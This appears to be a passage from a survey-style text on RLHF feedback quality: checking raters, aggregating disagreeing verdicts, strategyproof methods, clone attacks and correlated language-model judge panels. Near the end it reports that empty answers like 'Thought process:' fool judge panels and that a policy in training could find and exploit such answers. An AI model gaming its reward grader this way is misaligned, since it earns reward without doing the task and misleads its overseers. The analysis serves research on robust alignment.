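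Zhu and Kang found much the same with human errors. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and found that 372 needed correcting. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 percentage points less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. Adjusting the rewards with the forward correction left a gap of 5.1 to 16.3 points, and one model did significantly worse than it had without the adjustment. This is the closest available test of whether a single error rate can stand in for human mistakes, although the people involved wrote reference answers rather than judging a model's work.

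### Collecting verdicts that make estimation possible

These methods can work only if the right raters judge the right items. The easiest requirement to meet is a stable identifier for each rater, which can be a number without a name. Several raters must also judge some of the same items. In MultiPref, a few raters had reliability estimates below 0.4, and Huang and colleagues traced these mainly to raters who had judged very few comparisons. A developer who dropped everyone below a cut-off would have removed people mainly because there was too little data on them.

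Assigning items to raters at random keeps a rater's severity from being confused with the effect of the topic. Even a little mixing can help, as it did in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment when a tenth of the training examples broke the link between question type and standard.

**Known-answer checks.** A developer can mix items whose correct verdict it already knows into a rater's work. This suits a written rule, such as a requirement to cite a source, because an expert can confirm whether an answer follows it. The number of checks depends on the precision required. The formula in *Noise-corrected GRPO* implies that estimating $J$ to within 10 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence and a true $J$ of 0.7, takes about 1,800 good answers and 1,800 bad ones. Estimating it to within 30 per cent takes about 200 of each. That is affordable for one automatic grader but expensive for each of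 200 people. The known bad answers should also resemble the policy's real mistakes, because a rater who spots an altered number may still miss an unsourced dose that sounds responsible.

Checks against an expert are much less informative when the question is which answer is better. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, modelled a rater who judges carefully a share $\eta$ of the time and guesses otherwise. The rater then agrees with an expert with probability

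$$\frac{1+c\,\eta}{2}$$

where $c$ measures how clear the preferences are and how far careful people share them. If $c = 0.2$, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 60 per cent of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the items agrees 58 per cent of the time. Telling them apart with a 5 per cent error rate in each direction takes about 6,500 checks. Under more favourable assumptions, Liu and colleagues found that three of four real preference datasets would still need 100 to 500 checks per rater. For someone who judges 1,000 pairs a week, the expert might as well do much of the work.

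**Repeated items.** They recommend showing raters some pairs twice. If a careful rater gives a random verdict on a share $\delta$ of the second showings, the two verdicts match with probability

$$\frac{1+(1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, the careful rater repeats her earlier choice 95 per cent of the time and the partial guesser 86 per cent. About 100 repeats can tell the two apart, because the test no longer depends on whether the rater shares the expert's taste. Like the repeats Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, this test can't detect lasting leniency or a habit of always picking the longer answer.

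Liu and colleagues also analysed how to pay raters when the company can check only a sample of their work. One contract pays a bonus if enough of the $n$ checks succeed. The other raises pay in proportion to the share that succeed. Both leave the company worse off than if it could see the rater's effort directly. For large $n$, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ with the bonus and $1/n$ with proportional pay. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut it to about 44 per cent of its earlier size with the bonus, and to 25 per cent with proportional pay.

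These proofs are about an idealised rater who weighs pay against effort, so they don't show how much more carefully real raters would work. Both contracts also reward only what the checks measure. If the company pays for matching verdicts on repeated items, Ruth earns as much as Ines. Only checks against the written rule would give Ruth a reason to become stricter.

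## Combining raters who disagree or misreport

A developer who knows exactly how lenient Ruth is may still not know how to treat her dissent. It might be an error to correct, evidence that the rule is wrong about sports supplements, or a vote that deserves to count. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) calls these views of raters extension, evidence and authority.

### Error, evidence or vote

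On the extension view, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. A rater who departs from that judgement is wrong, and the designers can overrule her. This keeps responsibility with the company, which can't then blame its raters for what its chatbot says. Coyne adds that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products talk, so the view suits matters of style. OpenAI's InstructGPT team openly adopted this view, writing that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They used 75 per cent agreement with the researchers as a flexible cut-off when choosing raters.

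The evidence view rests on the fact that raters may know things the designers don't. If a pharmacist rejects a dose because the source cited for it is out of date, the developer should change its mind. The developer needs experts for factual questions like this one, and a representative sample for questions about what a community finds offensive. A split vote is part of the answer to the second kind of question. If 30 per cent of people find a joke offensive, labelling it "not offensive" by majority vote discards that information.

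Other questions, such as whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy, have no independent answer, or have one that reasonable people keep disagreeing about. On the authority view, a group of raters can settle such a question fairly without having to be right, much as a legislature does, but a lone annotator lacks the authority to do so. Coyne argues that the group must be random or representative, and that the company probably has to agree to accept its decisions.

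One answer about medicines can raise all three kinds of question. Whether it follows the company's rule on sources is a question of extension. Whether the dose is correct, one of Coyne's examples, is a question of evidence. Whether chatbots should give doses to anyone who asks could be a question for the public.

The choice affects how a developer should check its raters. Testing them against the developer's labels makes sense for the rule on sources. On a panel meant to represent the public, the same test would remove people for holding the views they were there to express. Coyne points out that many instructions leave the choice open. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but the instructions didn't specify whose standard to use. Some raters may have followed company policy and others their own views, which could explain part of the low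 agreement between raters in such projects.

Coyne recommends a separate process for each quality, with its own raters and its own way of combining their ratings. The developer would still have to decide how much each quality counts in the final reward.

### Three rules, three answers

Suppose strict, moderate and lenient raters score three possible answers from 0 to 10. The last three columns show the mean across all raters, the median rater's score, and the score from the least satisfied group.

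| Answer | Strict (40%) | Moderate (40%) | Lenient (20%) | Mean | Median | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose, no source | 3 | 5 | 10 | 5.2 | 5 | 3 |
| Dose with a source | 6 | 6 | 1 | 5.0 | 6 | 1 |
| No dose | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4 |

The mean favours the unsourced dose, the median favours the sourced one, and the rule that protects the worst-off group (often called max-min) favours giving no dose.

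When scores are averaged, the lenient group decides the result. If its members had scored the unsourced dose at 8 instead of 10, the mean would have been 4.8 and the sourced dose would have won. Anyone in the group who thinks the answer deserves an 8 therefore has a reason to exaggerate.

They have no such reason under the median. However high they score the unsourced dose, its median stays at 5, and no score they give can move the sourced dose's median from 6. But the 20 per cent would have just as little effect on the medians if they were pharmacists who had noticed that the source was out of date.

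Max-min is the easiest of the three for a small group to manipulate. If the lenient raters report 0 instead of 4 for the answer with no dose, its lowest score falls to 0 and the answer with the unsourced dose wins with 3. This would work even if they made up only 1 per cent of raters, because group size doesn't affect the result.

### Why the average is the natural target

Comparisons show only how far apart a rater places two answers, so they would stay the same if every lenient rater's scores rose by 5. The unsourced dose would still have the highest mean, because every answer's mean would rise by 1. But the max-min choice would change to the sourced dose, whose lowest score would rise from 1 to 6. The median choice can change too, since adding 4 to the strict raters' scores would give the unsourced dose the highest median.

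Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that under mild conditions, a weighted sum is the only way to combine people's rewards if adding a constant to anyone's rewards must leave the ranking of answers unchanged. The effect of replacing one answer with another can then depend only on how much each person's reward changes. The effects of two replacements in a row must also add up, and only a linear formula meets both requirements. Equal weights are the natural default because any others count some people more than others.

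The proof applies to a single policy that has to serve everyone and learns from comparisons. Other rules would be possible if all raters used a scoring scale in the same way, but using scores would bring back the problem of severity. Averaging also requires inferring how much people care from how predictably they choose. A rater with a reward gap of 3 between two answers picks the better one 95 per cent of the time, so a decisive person counts as caring more than a hesitant one, regardless of what each stands to gain.

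Ordinary training doesn't maximise this average, because it ranks answers by Borda count, which measures how often each answer wins comparisons with the others. In one of the paper's examples, three equally large groups judge summaries. The first group values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second values short summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0. The third values medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. But medium summaries win 50.3 per cent of their comparisons with each alternative, so ordinary training ranks them first even though no group strongly wants them.

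### What a second verdict adds

Earlier work showed that anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average reward gap between two answers, and Shirali and colleagues extend this result to any continuous model of how people choose. Suppose everyone in one population picks a sourced answer over an unsourced one two thirds of the time, while in another, half of the raters pick it 99 per cent of the time and the other half about 34 per cent. Both populations pick the sourced answer about two thirds of the time overall, but the average reward gap is 0.69 in the first and 2.0 in the second. Collecting a second verdict from each rater helps to recover the average.

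When each rater gives one verdict, the sourced answer wins 67 per cent of the time in both populations. If each rater judged the pair twice, independently, 44 per cent of raters in the uniform population would choose the sourced answer both times, compared with 55 per cent in the divided one.

Shirali and colleagues use this kind of information to correct direct preference optimisation. Their method needs each example to be linked to one other that the same person labelled. From these links it estimates $V$, the variance of the reward gap between people, and then predicts how often an answer wins:

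$$P \approx \sigma(d) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(d)\,V$$

Here $d$ is the average gap, $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry curve and $\sigma''$ is its second derivative. Disagreement moves the win rate towards one half. With an average gap of 1 and a variance of 1, the formula gives a win rate of 69 per cent, rather than the 73 per cent expected without disagreement. From 69 per cent, an ordinary method would estimate a gap of about 0.8, while the corrected method would recover the true gap of 1. The formula is an approximation, and in the paper's experiments a stronger correction than the theoretical one worked better.

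A developer could learn the best policy exactly, given enough data, if every type of user judged every pair of answers. If the types judge independently, the odds that they all prefer answer A rather than all preferring B are $e$ raised to the sum of their reward gaps. For example, if three types have gaps of 2, 1 and −1.5, the odds are $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. From these odds, the developer can recover the sum, 1.5, and divide by three to get the average gap, 0.5.

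The drawback is that only about 14 per cent of the verdicts on that pair would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method that trains the policy directly can use the rest and still be sure of reaching the best policy. A developer can avoid discarding those verdicts by training a separate reward model for each type of user, but that takes more computation and storage.

### A rater who exaggerates

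The raters discussed so far report what they think. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who use their judgments to pull the final policy towards their own preferences. In its model, each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer. She judges a fixed set of pairs of answers, but can do so as if her weights were different.

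Suppose Ines and Tomas give a source a weight of 1, Ruth gives it −1, and none of them cares whether an answer fits on one line. The policy can write either a long answer with a source or a one-line answer without one. If all three raters report honestly, the long answer gets an average reward of 1/3 and the short one gets 0, so the policy cites its source.

Now Ruth judges as if she gave one-line answers a weight of 3. When neither answer cites a source, she picks the one-line answer 95 per cent of the time instead of half the time. The short answer's average reward rises to 1, and the policy stops citing sources. Ruth wanted this result and got it by exaggerating her preference for one-line answers.

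Kleine Buening and colleagues study an existing method that maximises average benefit using cautious estimates. They prove that one rater can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating the importance of an irrelevant feature. They also show that an existing max-min method can be manipulated. The effect on the policy doesn't depend on the rater's motive. If Ruth really cared that much about one-line answers, she would move the policy just as far, although the developer might then want her to.

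Preventing manipulation completely can greatly reduce the average benefit. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. The researchers treat such a method as a voting rule and apply the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about elections. It implies that the method must either always follow one fixed rater or only choose between two fixed options. In the worst case, a strategyproof method with $k$ raters achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit, which is a third for three raters and half a per cent for 200. This limit doesn't show how much a typical group would lose.

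### A median that limits the gain from lying

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that limits, but does not eliminate, what a rater can gain by lying. It fits a separate reward function to each rater's verdicts, with a margin of error. For each feature, it takes the median of the raters' weights. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward across the medians those margins allow.

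If the estimates are precise, the median weight in the example is 1 for citing a source and 0 for fitting on one line, whatever Ruth reports, so the policy keeps citing its sources.

Having each rater judge four times as many pairs halves the limit on what a rater can gain by lying. The pairs must cover a wide range of answers, including kinds that a good policy would never give. The limit on how far the policy falls short of the best one has two parts. The first is proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$ and the second to $k/\sqrt{n}$, where $k$ is the number of raters and $n$ is the number of pairs each rater judges. Adding raters therefore shrinks the first part, but a developer who doubles their number needs four times as many verdicts from each to stop the second part from growing.

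The guarantees also assume that the policy can combine features freely. A policy that can't fit a source on one line breaks that assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover the example even though the median works there. The theorem also doesn't cover raters who coordinate. If Tomas joined Ruth, the two would set the median.

A median can't match the average in every population either. In the earlier example about college admissions, four fifths of users slightly preferred an answer that left out Pell Grants. The median weight on explaining the grant would therefore be negative, and the much larger benefit to low-income students would not affect it.

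### Changing the ranking with honest verdicts

A reward model's ranking depends on which answers are in the pool, so a small change to the pool can alter the ranking. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two answers swap places when a third answer's share of the pool rises from 2 to 4 per cent.

Someone could exploit this by adding near-duplicates, such as copies of an answer with one adjective changed. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that such copies can substantially change the rewards that ordinary training produces. A rater who writes her own questions, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, might be able to shift the rewards by filling a dataset with similar exchanges, without giving any false verdicts.

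The proposed remedy gives an answer less weight when the dataset contains similar ones. In a test on answers to one prompt, with language models as raters, near-duplicates changed the rewards much less than they did under ordinary training. But the method relies on the assumption that raters value similar answers similarly. This may not hold for the dose rule, since adding a source can change the verdict while leaving most of the wording the same. The method also doesn't protect against false verdicts.

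### Nine judges, about two votes

A majority vote becomes more accurate with more voters only if they tend to make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine language-model judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the label that most of 100 people had chosen as correct.

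The errors of any two judges had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula that Xin applied to grading errors within a group, the panel carried as much information as

$$\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

independent judges. The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of 1,000 questions. A simulation with independent errors gave about 94 per cent, and the best single judge scored 71.8 per cent. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points, although a developer would need correct labels to know which judge that was. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

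Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. The three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different companies, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.9. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar pattern when judges chose between two answers. Ten judges built from five small open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were much more accurate, at about 92 per cent each, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

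A higher effective number doesn't guarantee a better panel. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The combined panel's majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models on their own.

The implied number of independent judges can rise as a panel gets worse. In another experiment, the researchers kept the judges' votes but reversed the correct label on some pairs, choosing pairs on which judges with a known bias had strongly supported the answer that now became wrong. With 20 per cent of labels reversed, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the implied number of independent judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0. But verdicts shared by at least three quarters of the judges were right only 79 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent when 5 per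 cent of labels were reversed.

Human raters may be more independent. Kohli estimated that ten people's votes were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of question. But the estimate treats people as interchangeable. It also uses the majority answer of the same people as the correct label, so a mistake that most of them shared would count as correct.

### Combining correlated judges

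Researchers disagree about how much a better combination rule can help. Kohli found that neither the Dawid-Skene method nor weighting judges by their accuracy closed more than 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Weighting judges by the correlations between their errors closed 21 per cent of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

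*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains. Its method treats judges' scores as a mixture of true quality and shared influences, such as a liking for long answers. It separates the two without correct labels, using how the scores vary together. With 11 to 20 small judges, it had the lowest error on all six scoring datasets, up to 26.8 per cent below that of a majority vote. One of its two versions was also the most accurate method on five of six classification and preference datasets. But the choice of version mattered. On one preference dataset, one was right 69.5 per cent of the time and the other 54.3 per cent, compared with 62.6 per cent for a majority vote.

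Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured success. On one of Kohli's datasets, the Dawid-Skene method closed about a tenth of the gap, which meant 7 per cent fewer errors. The judges also differed, and Zhao and colleagues' smaller models may have had more superficial biases for a method to remove. Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit as the others, but did not test it.

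CARE also has to identify which shared pattern reflects quality. By default, it assumes that quality causes the strongest variation the judges share. If all the judges responded more strongly to the pharmacist line than to whether a dose had a source, CARE could mistake that preference for quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers when the assumption is in doubt.

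Zhao and colleagues also tested CARE on empty answers that fool judges. A majority vote accepted "Thought process:" 67 per cent of the time, whereas CARE never did. But CARE accepted "Solution" 37 per cent of the time and three other empty answers 39 to 50 per cent of the time. A policy in training would need to find only one of these answers to exploit CARE.

Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has tested either Kohli's or Zhao and colleagues' approach inside reinforcement learning. The closest evidence is a small experiment by Hossain and colleagues, who trained models with direct preference optimisation on examples that a panel had approved. When at least 20 per cent of the labels were corrupted, the models separated good answers from bad ones less clearly, but any change in how often they preferred the right answer was too small to confirm. The dataset in that experiment was fixed, whereas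 a policy's answers change during reinforcement learning. A combination rule fitted at the start may therefore no longer suit the panel by the end.
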